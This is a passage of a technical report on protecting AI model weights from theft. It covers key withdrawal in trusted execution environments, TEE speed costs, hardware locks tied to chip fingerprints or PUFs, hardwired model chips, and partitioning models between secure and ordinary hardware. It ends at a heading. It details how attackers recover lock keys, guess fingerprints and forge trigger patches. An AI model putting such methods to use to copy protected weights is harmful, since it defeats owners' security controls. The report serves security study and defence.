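If the bank stops paying, or someone discovers that it has resold access, the laboratory can tell the broker to refuse further requests. OPAQUE presents this withdrawal of access as one of WCM's functions, and Nvidia's acceptance tests include it. In Nvidia's version, after the provider disables a key, decryption fails the next time the machine boots or the service starts.

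The weakness is that disabling the key may not stop a model that is already running. Attestation usually happens only at start-up, and a machine with the weights in memory no longer needs the key. If the bank started its server in March and the laboratory disables the key in June, the model can keep answering questions until somebody restarts the server, even if the server is cut off from the internet.

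A restart should end the access, but this depends on where the broker is. If the broker is at the laboratory, an offline machine can't reach it and gets no key. If it is on the bank's premises, as in Nvidia's flow, the model stays available when the connection to the laboratory fails. But the bank could also disconnect the broker from the laboratory before the withdrawal arrives, and the broker would then keep applying the old policy.

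The laboratory could shorten the wait by writing an expiry into the approved program. The program would request permission every few hours and erase the weights if it got none. The bank couldn't remove this check without changing the measurement and losing the key. This resembles the offline licensing that CNAS proposed for chips, applied to a single model. The scheme needs a clock that the operator can't turn back, and the customer would lose use of the model if an outage blocked permission for longer than the permitted interval.

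No form of withdrawal affects a copy outside the TEE. Anyone who has taken the readable weights can use them without the key. If somebody has taken k, they can still decrypt any old copy of C after the laboratory changes the key, because the change protects only files encrypted afterwards.

### The cost in speed

A TEE takes extra time to encrypt data that an ordinary server leaves unencrypted. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) measured this delay on Intel processors and on a rented H100. The group is at ETH Zurich and was partly supported by Intel. They tested two Intel technologies, TDX and the older Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which isolates a single application instead of a whole virtual machine.

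For newer GPUs, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* compares protected and unprotected runs on one server with eight Nvidia B200s. Its authors work for Confidential AI, so the measurements are independent of Nvidia but not of the confidential computing industry.

In the table below, the Llama 2 figures come from the ETH group, the B200 figures from Confidential AI and the B300 figures from Nvidia. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

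| Hardware | Model and workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX, one processor | Llama 2, 1,024 tokens in, 128 out | 4.8–6.2% |
| Intel TDX, one processor | Llama 2, 1,024 tokens in, 128 out | 5.5–10.7% |
| Intel TDX, two processors | Llama 2 | 12.1–23.8% |
| One H100 | Llama 2 7B, various loads | 4.4–7.5% |
| One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B, 16–64 requests at once | 34–39% |
| One B200, patched software | Qwen2.5-72B, 1–32 requests at once | under 1% |
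| Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out | 1.5% |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out | 2.8–3.6% |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 1,024 tokens in, 256 out | 14.4% |
| Eight B200s | Training models of 41 and 43 billion parameters, 10–13% in the main settings | up to 24% in an 8-bit format |
| B300s | Qwen3.5-397B, 4–256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% |

Nvidia advertises up to 98 per cent of normal performance. In its own results, only two of the 14 combinations of load and prompt length reach that figure, and the average loss is about 3.9 per cent. Nvidia also used patched software. Judging by the two rows for a single B200, the loss might have been much larger without it.

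Very little of the loss on a GPU comes from the model's arithmetic. Most of it comes from communication. A processor sends the GPU a stream of small instructions, and in protected mode each one goes through an encrypted channel. On a single B200 this raised the cost of an instruction from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. The extra time for each step of text generation is therefore roughly

extra time ≈ N × 12 microseconds

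where N is the number of instructions in the step. Qwen3.5-9B, running on a common serving program called vLLM, needed about 185 instructions per step, which gives 2.2 milliseconds. The measured step went from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds, and output fell by a third. The fixed delay matters less when the server handles more requests in each step.

Programmers can also avoid most of it by recording a whole sequence of instructions and submitting it at once. In a synthetic test with 181 instructions per step, protected mode made each step 2.41 times as long without recording and 1.04 times as long with it. However, the 12 microseconds is a minimum, and each instruction took about 31 microseconds with eight GPUs in the protected group.

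The large loss for Qwen3-8B has a different cause. In protected mode, the GPU had to wait while the serving software copied each new token back to the processor, whereas normally it starts on the next step during the copy. At the heaviest load, the GPU's utilisation fell from 74 to 57 per cent. Confidential AI's researchers moved the copying to a separate thread, which cut the loss on a single GPU to under 1 per cent in most tests. The patch was not yet standard in the serving programs they used, so a customer who installs one without it could lose a third of the machine's output.

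Software can't remove the slowdown caused by encrypting the links between GPUs. When several GPUs share each layer of a model, they have to exchange results after every layer. Encryption reduced the bandwidth of these exchanges by about 10 per cent and made small messages take four times as long. The GPUs exchange the most data while they process the prompt, which is why encryption slowed MiniMax-M2.7 much more with short answers than with long ones. Operators can reduce the traffic by splitting the model differently or by using fewer GPUs. Four B200s delivered 94 per cent of the output of eight, with about half the loss from encryption.

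On Intel's processors, by contrast, Chrapek and colleagues attribute much of the slowdown to memory encryption. They found that running in any virtual machine, protected or not, added 1.8 to 5.4 per cent overhead. Models too big for one processor's memory slowed down more, because neither technology properly placed data near the processor that needed it. With two processors, SGX's overhead reached 230 per cent. The processors were still cheaper for small loads, with a confidential H100 costing up to twice as much per token, but this advantage disappeared at 128 simultaneous requests.

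These figures describe machines that are already running. Confidential AI does not measure attestation or start-up, so it gives no figure for the delay that key release adds. It does measure the speed of the path that carries weights from the processor to the GPU. In one test, the path ran at 3.5 gigabytes a second instead of 51.6, so 100 gigabytes of weights would take about 29 seconds to load instead of 2. Another test reached about 10 gigabytes a second. Either loading delay is tolerable if the model then runs for weeks.

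The researchers tested only one server, which leaves a bigger gap in the evidence because the largest models may need several. Protected mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU's memory and the network card, so data sent between servers have to go through the processors at both ends.

### What Blackwell encrypts that the H100 did not

The H100 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, and the B200 and B300 to its successor, Blackwell. Blackwell's clearest improvement is that it encrypts NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, which Hopper does not. An operator with several H100s must either leave that traffic exposed or send it through the CPU, which is slower. On the B200 and B300, the encryption covers up to eight GPUs. Confidential AI measured a loss of bandwidth consistent with this, but did not test whether the encryption resists an attacker.

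The H100 also leaves its own memory unencrypted, according to Chrapek and colleagues. Its access controls are meant to keep the operator's software out, but the memory chips still hold readable weights. They write that Blackwell's B100 encrypts this memory, but they could not test one because no cloud company yet offered it in protected mode. They expected the encryption to slow the GPU noticeably. On the B200, work limited by arithmetic showed almost no slowdown. The memory could still be encrypted, since encryption built into the hardware might slow the GPU very little.

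Nvidia released Blackwell's protections in stages, so a customer needs to check the driver version as well as the name of the chip. Release notes for the 580-series drivers, for example, listed protected mode for a single B200 as generally available but without key rotation, the regular replacement of the keys that encrypt the chip's traffic.

### Which developers run their models this way?

Nvidia has published two relevant designs, one for containers and one for proprietary models on customers' virtual machines. Nvidia's *Release Notes* describe the container design's first generally available version, which supports the H100 and H200. The virtual-machine design, last updated in June 2026, includes a version built with Fortanix, which sells key-management software. The design's example validation uses an RTX PRO 6000, a smaller Blackwell card than the B200. Both designs show that the components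 work together, but not how many laboratories have handed over a model.

Fewer statements describe actual use, and most of those come from suppliers. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Dell and the AI developer SpaceXAI as using protected Blackwell GPUs to guard proprietary weights in companies' own data centres. It also lists Deepgram, which makes voice models, as working with Fortanix to keep its weights encrypted on customers' premises. These are short marketing notices, and the one about SpaceXAI does not name the model or any customer.

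Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes how confidential computing could be used to run a model, with the model's owner as one of three parties. It is a design paper and does not show that Anthropic runs Claude this way. Apple does run its own models on attested servers in Private Cloud Compute, but mainly to protect users' data, and the servers are in data centres that Apple or Google controls. A laboratory that sends its weights to a building its customer controls faces a different risk.

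Developers that use several kinds of chip also can't apply one key-release policy everywhere until each chip can produce evidence that a broker will accept. Anthropic, for example, had partnerships in November 2025 with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose clouds offer different hardware. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a blog post by elsiejang1, reported after an industry workshop in October 2025 that Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, did not yet support confidential computing.

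## Can a model be made to work only on chosen hardware?

Encryption with key release protects a model only until somebody gets a readable copy of its weights. Hardware locking is meant to make even that copy of little use on other machines. It could also suit devices that have no trusted execution environment (TEE). Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024) compared ten AI chips in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, and only Nvidia's H100 and H200 had a TEE.

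The group, from Imperial College London, the University of Cambridge and Google DeepMind, divides locks into soft and hard. A soft-locked model performs normally on authorised hardware but is much less accurate, or much slower, on other machines. A hard-locked model does no better than random guessing on other machines. Both definitions assume a thief who has the weights and knows the model's design but lacks the authorised hardware. The group warns that none of its locks provides security on its own, because a knowledgeable attacker with enough effort and access could get around it. The locks are meant to supplement encryption and secure hardware.

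### Soft locks

Developers often shrink a trained model so that it needs fewer resources to run. Pruning sets the smallest weights to zero, so that a suitable chip can skip them. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. Chips differ in which of these methods they support. Five of the ten chips in the comparison could speed up work on pruned models, for example, and only two could calculate with 4-bit integers. A soft lock exploits these differences by making a model accurate in one form and useless in another.

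To create one, Clifford and colleagues train an existing model a little further with the loss

L(f(x, p₁), y) + λ(ε − L(f(x, p₂), y))²

A loss is a number that training is meant to reduce. Here x is an input, y is the correct answer, and f(x, p) is the model's output with a fraction p of its weights pruned. L measures the error in that output. The authorised level of pruning is p₁ and the forbidden level is p₂. The first term shrinks as the model improves at p₁. The second term shrinks as the error at p₂ approaches ε, a deliberately bad target, and λ sets how much the second term counts.

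The experiments used λ = 1 and ε = 5. With cross-entropy, the usual error measure for classifiers, an error of 5 means the model gives the correct answer a probability of e⁻⁵, or about 0.7 per cent. Guessing evenly among ten classes would give that answer 10 per cent, so the training pushes the pruned model towards being confidently wrong. A fixed target also keeps the second term from outweighing the first, which could happen if training made the error at p₂ as large as possible.

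The same loss works with number formats in place of pruning levels. The table below shows some of the results. ResNet and ViT are image classifiers, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes. BERT is an early language model, and the MRPC task is to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Int8 means 8-bit integers, FP32 is the standard 32-bit format for numbers with a decimal point, and MiniFloat is a shorter version of FP32.

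| Model and task | Authorised form | Forbidden form | Accuracy, authorised | Accuracy, forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Full | 5% pruned | 89% | 22% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Full | 50% pruned | 93% | 10% |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-100 | Full | 5% pruned | 69% | 6% |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-100 | Full | 50% pruned | 93% | 0% |
| BERT, MRPC | Full | 5% pruned | 84% | 69% |
| BERT, MRPC | Full | 50% pruned | 86% | 32% |
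| ResNet18 | FP32 | 8-bit MiniFloat | 90% | 25% |
| ResNet50 | 16-bit MiniFloat | Int8 | 91% | 10% |
| ResNet18 | Int8 | 8-bit MiniFloat | 47% | 41% |

Pruning alone explains little of the damage to the image classifiers. An unlocked ResNet18 lost only 6 points on CIFAR-10 when the researchers pruned half its weights. The evidence from BERT is weaker, because the unlocked model lost 53 points on CoLA, a grammar task, when half its weights were pruned, as many as the locked model lost.

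The lock failed in the last row of the table. The unlocked model scored 88 per cent with Int8, and the lock lowered the legitimate user's score by 41 points and the thief's by only 6 points more. The researchers think the two 8-bit formats are too similar for this training to separate them.

In the pruning tests, the authorised form was the full model. The lock therefore keeps a thief from pruning the model to run it with fewer computing resources, but it doesn't hinder a thief whose machine can run the full model.

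Thieves can also remove a soft lock. When Clifford and colleagues retrained locked ResNets on CIFAR-100, those locked at 50 per cent pruning recovered most of their accuracy after about five epochs, or passes through the training data, but those locked at 5 or 25 per cent never fully recovered. Retraining requires suitable data, which the thief may not have. Adding random noise to the weights requires no data and much less computation, but it restored a good deal of accuracy in some tests and hardly any in others.

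A lock set at 50 per cent pruning affects only a narrow range around that level, so a thief could avoid it by pruning slightly less. A lock set at 5 per cent also ruins the model at higher pruning levels, but it lowered the ResNets' authorised accuracy by up to 10 points.

A thief who wants full accuracy without retraining can make an unsuitable chip emulate the operations it lacks. The researchers measured the resulting slowdown on an Nvidia RTX A6000 running OPT-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. Emulating sparse arithmetic cut the speed from 4,692 to 2,468 tokens a second, and emulating Int8 arithmetic cut it from 3,505 to 1,865, leaving slightly over half the original speed in both cases. These tests measured only speed and did not use a locked copy of OPT. The sparse version also had 99.5 per cent of its weights set to zero, far more than in any of the accuracy tests.

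The researchers suggest using soft locks to discourage casual misuse, and doubling the running cost might do that. But the extra cost would be small for someone who had avoided paying to train a frontier model.

### Hard locks

In a hard lock, the owner measures a property of the device, called a fingerprint, and uses it as the key to encrypt the model's weights. Each time an authorised device loads the model, it measures its own fingerprint and decrypts the weights, so nobody has to store or send a key. But the decrypted weights are then in ordinary memory, where an attacker who controls the machine can copy them.

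Clifford and colleagues propose three fingerprints. For the clock fingerprint, a short program makes a GPU add numbers repeatedly and counts the clock cycles this takes. The lowest count, written as five hexadecimal digits, is the fingerprint. An RTX 3090 gives 4b85a and an A100 gives 4b059. On some older GPUs the count varies from run to run.

Another fingerprint comes from rounding errors. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Different GPUs and different versions of their software carry out the same calculation in different orders. The researchers' program runs one input through a small neural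 network in batches of several sizes, collects the tiny differences between the outputs, and hashes them.

This hash is 256 bits long, but it is much easier to guess than a random 256-bit number. GPUs of the same model with the same software produce the same hash, and anyone who has such a GPU can run the published program. Earlier research on convolutions, a standard operation in image models, found at most four distinct patterns of rounding error per convolution, which provide at most two bits of secrecy. Updating the software also changes the hash. An H100 produced different hashes with versions 1.13 and 2.2 of PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, so a routine update could lock out the legitimate user.

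The remaining proposal is to use a PUF, which can distinguish individual chips of the same model.

The researchers also compare three ways to scramble the weights. The obvious one is AES, a standard encryption method, with a hash of the fingerprint as the key. But a thief can recognise a wrong guess without running the model, because decrypting with the wrong key gives values spread evenly over the whole range, whereas real weights usually cluster around an average.

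Shuffling the weights hides this clue. The fingerprint determines a random order for them, and a wrong guess at the fingerprint puts the same weights in the wrong places. Their overall statistics stay the same, so the thief has to run the model on test data to find out whether it works.

The third method spreads the weights evenly before encrypting them, so that both right and wrong guesses produce plausible weights. If the weights follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the formula

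Y = ½[1 + erf((X − μ)/(σ√2))]

turns each weight X into a value Y between 0 and 1, with all values about equally likely. (The function erf is the standard one for areas under a bell curve.) When the researchers tried this, the most extreme weights rounded to exactly 0 or 1 and became infinite on conversion back, which ruined the model. They replaced the formula with a look-up table based on the actual weights.

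All three methods worked on a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. With the right fingerprint, the model's accuracy was 95.4 per cent, the same as before locking, and with a wrong one it was 10 per cent, equal to chance. Hard locks were tested only on this model.

### The cost of guessing a fingerprint

On that small model, testing one guess took 0.3 seconds of processor time with plain AES, 1.3 seconds with the weights evenly spread first, and 2.7 seconds with shuffling. Five hexadecimal digits allow 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, clock fingerprints. Trying them all would take

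0.3 × 2²⁰ ≈ 315,000 seconds ≈ 87 hours

with plain AES and

2.7 × 2²⁰ ≈ 2.8 million seconds ≈ 33 days

with shuffling. These times are for one processor core. A thief with 100 cores would need less than an hour for AES and about eight hours for shuffling, and would on average succeed halfway through.

Testing each guess takes more computation with a larger model if the thief has to run the model to do it. Size matters much less with plain AES, because the thief could test a guess by decrypting a few thousand weights and looking at how they are distributed.

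A 256-bit key from a PUF would be impossible to guess. At 0.3 seconds each, 2²⁵⁶ guesses would take about 10⁶⁹ years.

However, a thief may not have to search for a clock fingerprint. GPUs of the same model share one, so a thief could get it by buying the right GPU. Different GPU models can also share a fingerprint, as the RTX 3080, a gaming card, does with the A40, which Nvidia sells for data centres. Clifford and colleagues also print the fingerprints they measured, which include 12 distinct values if two older GPUs with varying counts are left out. Trying all 12 on the test model would take about 4 seconds with AES and 32 seconds with shuffling.

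A clock lock may therefore stop an accidental or casual user with the wrong GPU, but not someone who owns the right model or can look up its fingerprint. It might also lock out some authorised users, because the lists give two different values for the RTX 4090 with the same software versions.

### Keys from a chip's manufacturing differences

Many devices already contain something that can serve as a PUF. *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (Li and Merchant, 2026) surveys 37 designs that use software to get device-specific responses from existing components. The best-known source is static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory inside most chips. When the power comes on, each SRAM cell settles at 0 or 1 before any program writes to it. Many cells usually settle at the same value each time, and the pattern of these values differs from chip to chip.

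The pattern is not perfectly stable. Temperature, voltage and ageing can flip 1 to 5 per cent of the bits between readings, according to *PDF* (2026), which describes a way to trace copied models with PUFs. If each bit has an independent 5 per cent chance of flipping, the chance that a 256-bit reading exactly matches an earlier one is

0.95²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.000002

or about one in 500,000. A single wrong bit would produce a useless AES key.

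Designers correct these errors with a fuzzy extractor, which uses some extra stored data. In a toy version, the key bit is 1. The device repeats it five times, as 11111, and reads five PUF bits, 01101. It then stores a helper string, 10010, which has a 1 wherever the two differ. Suppose the PUF later gives 01001, with one bit flipped. The device flips the bits of this reading wherever the helper string has a 1, which gives 11011. The majority is 1, so the device has recovered the key bit without storing it.

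The correction uses up some of the PUF's randomness, since it turned five PUF bits into only one key bit. Some PUF bits can also be biased, unstable or related to one another, so a 10-bit PUF may distinguish only about 256 devices instead of 1,024, as *PDF* explains. A 256-bit key may therefore be easier to guess than its length suggests. Li and Merchant found only four studies that measured how much secrecy remained after correction or how much the helper data revealed.

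Reading the PUF can also be difficult. SRAM's start-up values can normally be read only while the device boots, so the device has to derive the key then. PUFs in main memory can be read later, but many wait for unrefreshed memory cells to lose their contents, which takes one to six minutes. A faster kind responds in 3 to 90 milliseconds, but needs control over memory timing that many devices don't allow. One GPU design overclocks the chip until it makes errors in matrix multiplication, but about 10 per cent of its response bits differed between readings on the same device.

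The bigger difficulty for a model's owner is an attacker who controls the software that reads the PUF. Li and Merchant warn that such an attacker may be able to query the PUF repeatedly and record its responses for later use. Anyone who can read the memory where the software puts a key can copy it, even if it is a good 256-bit key that nobody could guess. One design in their survey avoids this by decrypting the weights inside the chip with a key that a dedicated PUF circuit regenerates. However, that design requires a new chip, so it loses the advantage of using existing devices.

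Clifford and colleagues judge the strength of their proposed PUF lock from earlier measurements of SRAM in Nvidia GPUs. They publish fingerprinting programs only for the clock and rounding methods.

### Locks that stay on while the model runs

Another kind of lock keeps the weights locked even while the model runs. The authorised chip compensates for the lock as it calculates, so a thief who copies the weights from memory gets only the locked version. Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020) proposed one such scheme, the Hardware Protected Neural Network (HPNN), in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*. The owner trains the model to depend on a secret key, publishes the weights, and puts the key inside authorised chips.

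Each bit of the key controls one of the network's neurons, the units that add up weighted inputs. If a neuron's sum is z and its key bit is k, the chip uses

z′ = (−1)ᵏ z

which reverses the sign when k is 1. The weights adapt to these reversals during training and give poor answers without them. Running the published model without the key reduced accuracy by 73 to 80 percentage points across several networks and datasets. Chakraborty and colleagues also tested an attacker who fine-tunes the published model, and reported that the lock held up.

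In *Authority Backdoor*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) put the secret in the model's input. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called a trigger. Attackers normally use backdoors to make a model misbehave, but here the trigger makes it behave correctly. The researchers train the model on two versions of the data, one with the trigger and correct labels, and one without the trigger and with randomly chosen wrong labels.

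On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 was 94.13 per cent accurate with the trigger and 6.02 per cent accurate without it, compared with 94.23 per cent for an ordinary model. The 6.02 per cent is below the 10 per cent expected from guessing because training had steered the model away from the right answers.

The researchers then tested their lock against a thief who knows that a trigger exists but doesn't know its shape, colours or position. The thief uses optimisation to search for a patch, preferably a small one, that makes the stolen model correctly classify some labelled images. On CIFAR-10 the patch they found restored accuracy to 94.26 per cent, slightly more than the real trigger gave. (The paper's text puts the figure at 91.84 per cent.) The attack worked less well on Tiny ImageNet, which has many more classes.

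As a defence, they added randomised smoothing. They trained the model on images with random noise. To classify an input, the protected model labels many noisy copies of it and takes a majority vote. A small enough change to the image provably can't change the outcome of the vote. The table shows the results for ResNet-18. GTSRB is a collection of German road signs.

| | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Tiny ImageNet |
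|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 94.23% | 99.06% | 56.27% |
| Locked, with trigger | 94.13% | 98.55% | 53.03% |
| Locked, without trigger | 6.02% | 9.40% | 5.76% |
| Locked, with the attacker's patch | 94.26% | 97.62% | 14.10% |
| Smoothed lock, with trigger | 78.48% | 62.75% | 18.52% |
| Smoothed lock, with the attacker's patch | 14.18% | 14.24% | 12.86% |

Smoothing stopped the attack, but it made the model much worse for its authorised user. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by about 16 points, or 20 by another figure in the paper, and the road-sign classifier misclassified more than a third of signs. The mathematical guarantee covers only image changes below a certain size. It can't rule out every forged patch, because the genuine patch still unlocks the model.

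Yang and colleagues also tested fine-tuning as an attack, and it barely changed the locked model's accuracy. But they used only 100 images for ten epochs, and a thief might have far more data.

Their lock is supposed to depend on hardware because a PUF would generate the trigger. In the experiments, however, the trigger was a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, and the paper reports no measurements from a PUF. As tested, the trigger works on any machine, and anyone who sees a single image with the patch could copy it. A related study, *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation* (2026), did use noise measured on a real programmable chip, but to trace copied models to a device, not to lock them.

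If the secret is only a patch, the owner can add the lock without retraining the model. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues do this in *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* by changing a small number of weights directly. They add a neuron that responds to a secret patch in the corner of an image, and make other changes that disrupt the model unless this neuron responds. An owner could lock each customer's copy of a model differently. The lock is tied to hardware only if the owner hides the patch inside a device, and Sutton and colleagues tested the method only on vision models.

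### Locking a language model

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small image classifiers. Large language models are harder to lock in one respect, because they tolerate a lot of damage. *LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that Llama 2 13B lost only a little performance when researchers removed a quarter of its layers. Reversing the signs of a few randomly chosen neurons may hardly affect such a model.

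In tests on four language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, from Nvidia's Minitron family, HPNN's method caused only slight damage in most settings. A stronger version, aimed at more important neurons, did enough damage but was open to attack. The attacker treats each key bit as an adjustable number and tunes all of them until the stolen model's outputs match those of a licensed copy. For one of the 4-billion-parameter models, this attack recovered the whole key in several settings.

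*LLA* shuffles values instead of reversing their signs. It locks a single feed-forward block, a part of the model that multiplies its input X by one set of weights, W₁, applies a simple function σ, and multiplies the result by a second set, W₂. The locked version computes

Y = σ(XW₁) R K (KᵀRᵀW₂)

Here K shuffles the values between the two steps in an order that depends on the secret key, and Kᵀ restores their original order. R mixes the values, and Rᵀ undoes the mixing. The owner multiplies W₂ by Kᵀ and Rᵀ before releasing the model, and the authorised chip supplies K. The two shuffles cancel, so the block gives its original output. With the wrong key they don't cancel, and the block passes scrambled values to the rest of the model.

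The method shuffles the neurons that produce outliers, a few unusually large values on which language models depend heavily, because this does more damage with fewer key bits. Without further protection, an attacker could restore most of the model's ability by putting only the most important neurons back in order. The mixing step R spreads the influence of these neurons so that every part of the key matters.

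A wrong key made all four models unusable in every setting. With a key of 7,168 bits, the lock increased computation by less than 0.1 per cent. Li and colleagues' strongest attack recovered the positions of at most 86 per cent of the neurons when the lock protected 256 of them, and at most 38 per cent when it protected 8,192.

This is the best evidence so far that a hardware lock can work on a language model, but the test conditions were fairly easy. Each attack ran for at most two hours, and a thief with a valuable model could spend months. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker with enough computing power might avoid needing the key by training a replacement for the whole protected block. They ran all the experiments on a workstation with an ordinary Nvidia GPU. The locking circuit for the chip exists as a design, and they assume that nobody can read the key stored in it.

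The four models are much smaller and older than those leading developers now sell, and none of these studies tested a lock on a current frontier model. The researchers expect *LLA* to work better on larger models, which tend to have more outliers, but they have not shown this.

### Chips built for one model

A chip can also have a model built into it. Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, makes a chip called the HC1 that contains Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The factory writes the model's weights permanently into the chip's circuits as read-only memory, according to AI Central's *Hardwired*. The chip can run no other model, according to Heise's *AI inference cast in silicon*. AMD announced in August 2026 that it would buy Taalas, SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reported. The purchase was expected to be completed in the last quarter of the year, subject to regulators'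 approval, according to Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026).

Taalas promotes the design for its speed and low cost. Its chief executive, Bajic, writes in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the HC1 produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, nearly ten times as many as the fastest alternative. The company needs two months to turn a new model into a chip. To fit Llama onto the HC1, it compressed the weights to 3 and 6 bits, which reduced the quality of the answers. Bajic expects a second-generation chip with standard 4-bit numbers to avoid this problem, and planned to use it for a frontier model by winter.

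The HC1 chip runs only Llama 3.1 8B, but anyone can download that model and run it on other hardware, so building it into the chip doesn't keep its weights secret. A developer could use the same method for a model whose weights it has never released. Customers would then have no weight file to copy, and an intruder who took over the server couldn't change the weights in the chip.

The protection would still have gaps. The factory would need the weights to make the chip, so the developer would have to trust it with the model. A well-equipped laboratory might be able to take a chip apart and read the weights from its circuits. The HC1 also supports adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust the model's behaviour, and stores them in rewritable memory. Somebody who controlled the server could load an adapter that weakened the model's safeguards without changing the built-in weights. If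 the developer found a flaw in the built-in weights, it could try to correct the flaw with an adapter, but a larger change would require a new chip.

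## Does it help to run only part of a model in protected hardware?

Phones, cars and sensors often run AI models on the device to respond faster, to work without a connection or to keep the user's data private. The device's owner can then spend as long as they like attacking the model. *ShadowNet* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey of mobile apps in which 41 per cent of the models were stored unencrypted, which makes an attack easier. Encrypting the file only delays an attacker who can read the app's memory.

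Many phones have a TEE, usually Arm's TrustZone. It divides the processor into a "normal world", which runs the operating system and apps, and a "secure world" for small jobs such as managing keys. The secure world is too small for most models. On the HiKey 960, a development board with a phone's processor, it had 14 megabytes free for applications, while AlexNet, an old image classifier, takes up 242. The secure world usually can't use the GPU either. Running a whole model in a TEE can be up to 50 times slower, according to *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023).

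Partitioning is a compromise in which the TEE runs part of the model and the ordinary GPU runs the rest. The device's owner can copy everything on the GPU, so the designer tries to put only a part there that is of little use by itself. At best, the owner has only "black-box" access, meaning they can ask the model questions and read its answers. They can still train an imitation on those answers, but this usually takes many questions and produces a worse model.

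### Which part to protect

The simplest choice is to protect whole layers. In *DarkneTZ*, Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2020) ran a model's last layers in TrustZone and assumed that the attacker controlled the operating system. They chose the last layers because these reveal the most about the training data. They tested this defence against membership inference, in which the attacker tries to work out whether a particular record, such as a patient's scan, was in that data. Hiding only the output layer made the attack no better than random guessing and reduced performance by 3 per cent. Filling the secure memory with further layers reduced performance by up to 10 per cent.

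ShadowNet instead sends the heavy work to the GPU in disguise. Most of an image classifier's weights and computing time are in its linear layers, which multiply inputs by weights and add up the results. ShadowNet replaces each set of weights *w* in such a layer with

ŵ = λw + f

where λ is a secret number and *f* is a secret set of random values. Suppose a single weight is 3, λ is 2 and *f* is 5. The GPU sees a weight of 11. For an input of 4 it returns 44, from which the TEE subtracts 4 × 5 and gets 24. Dividing by λ gives 12, the same as 3 × 4. The TEE also masks the data that pass between layers, and runs the remaining, non-linear layers itself. On four image classifiers this increased the time per answer by 61 to 221 per cent, or by 48 to 284 milliseconds.

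*TensorShield*, a later design, selects more finely, protecting only the individual tensors (the blocks of weights that make up a layer) that would help a thief most.

### What a thief can do with the rest

Developers usually build a model for a phone by fine-tuning a public pretrained model on their own data, and a thief can download the same public model. Zhang and colleagues showed how much this helps an attacker who starts with the public model, copies in whatever weights the GPU exposes, and trains the result on the protected model's answers to a set of questions less than 1 per cent the size of the training set.

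They tried this on five partitioning designs, with three image classifiers and four datasets. The table shows the accuracy of one classifier's stolen copy, and the average accuracy over all 12 combinations of classifier and dataset as a multiple of what a black-box thief achieved.

| Protected part | Stolen ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | Average, relative to black-box |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.63% | 4.28× |
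| Last layer (DarkneTZ) | 70.11% | 3.92× |
| First four layers (Serdab) | 78.01% | 4.03× |
| Largest 1% of weights (Magnitude) | 74.84% | 3.91× |
| Random 20% of layers (SOTER) | 79.28% | 3.76× |
| Non-linear layers, the rest disguised (ShadowNet) | 78.51% | 4.28× |
| Everything | 15.41% | 1.00× |

On average, ShadowNet protected the models no better than leaving them completely exposed. The attacker could recover 95 per cent of the disguised weights by comparing them with the public model. DarkneTZ did worse against membership inference than in its own evaluation, where the attacker had no public model to start from.

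Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to fine-tuning the model before choosing which parts to protect. Fine-tuning on private data changes weights throughout the model, so any part that the designer later exposes contains some of what the model learned. Protecting more layers helps, but the designs then lose their speed advantage. To reduce theft to the black-box level, the TEE had to do an average of 82 per cent of the arithmetic when it protected the last layers, and 91 to 95 per cent under the three other schemes that allow this adjustment. The necessary share also varied widely between models and datasets, so a developer would have to find it by experiment each time.

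### Keeping private data out of the exposed part

Zhang and colleagues' own design, TEESlice, divides the model before training it. The public model stays unchanged and runs mostly on the GPU. The developer adds small "slices" between its layers, trains only those on the private data, then removes the least useful slices as long as accuracy stays within 1 per cent of the original model's. The remaining slices run in the TEE, so a thief who copies the weights on the GPU gets only the public model.

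The TEE did only about 5 per cent of the arithmetic, but stolen copies were on average just 1.23 times as accurate as copies made by black-box theft. In an extended version, *TEESlice* (2024), the figure was 1.32, compared with 3.85 for the best earlier design. Giving the thief many more answers to train on did not give a clear advantage over black-box theft.

The protected models were nearly as accurate as ordinary ones, though the accuracy of the ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100 fell from 79.94 to 76.79 per cent. They were much slower than unprotected models. On a desktop computer with Intel's SGX, ResNet18 processed 47 to 65 images a second with TEESlice, compared with 289 without protection and about 8 when it ran entirely inside the TEE. Developers have to use TEESlice from the start of training, so it can't protect a model that is already trained.

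### Choosing the critical tensors

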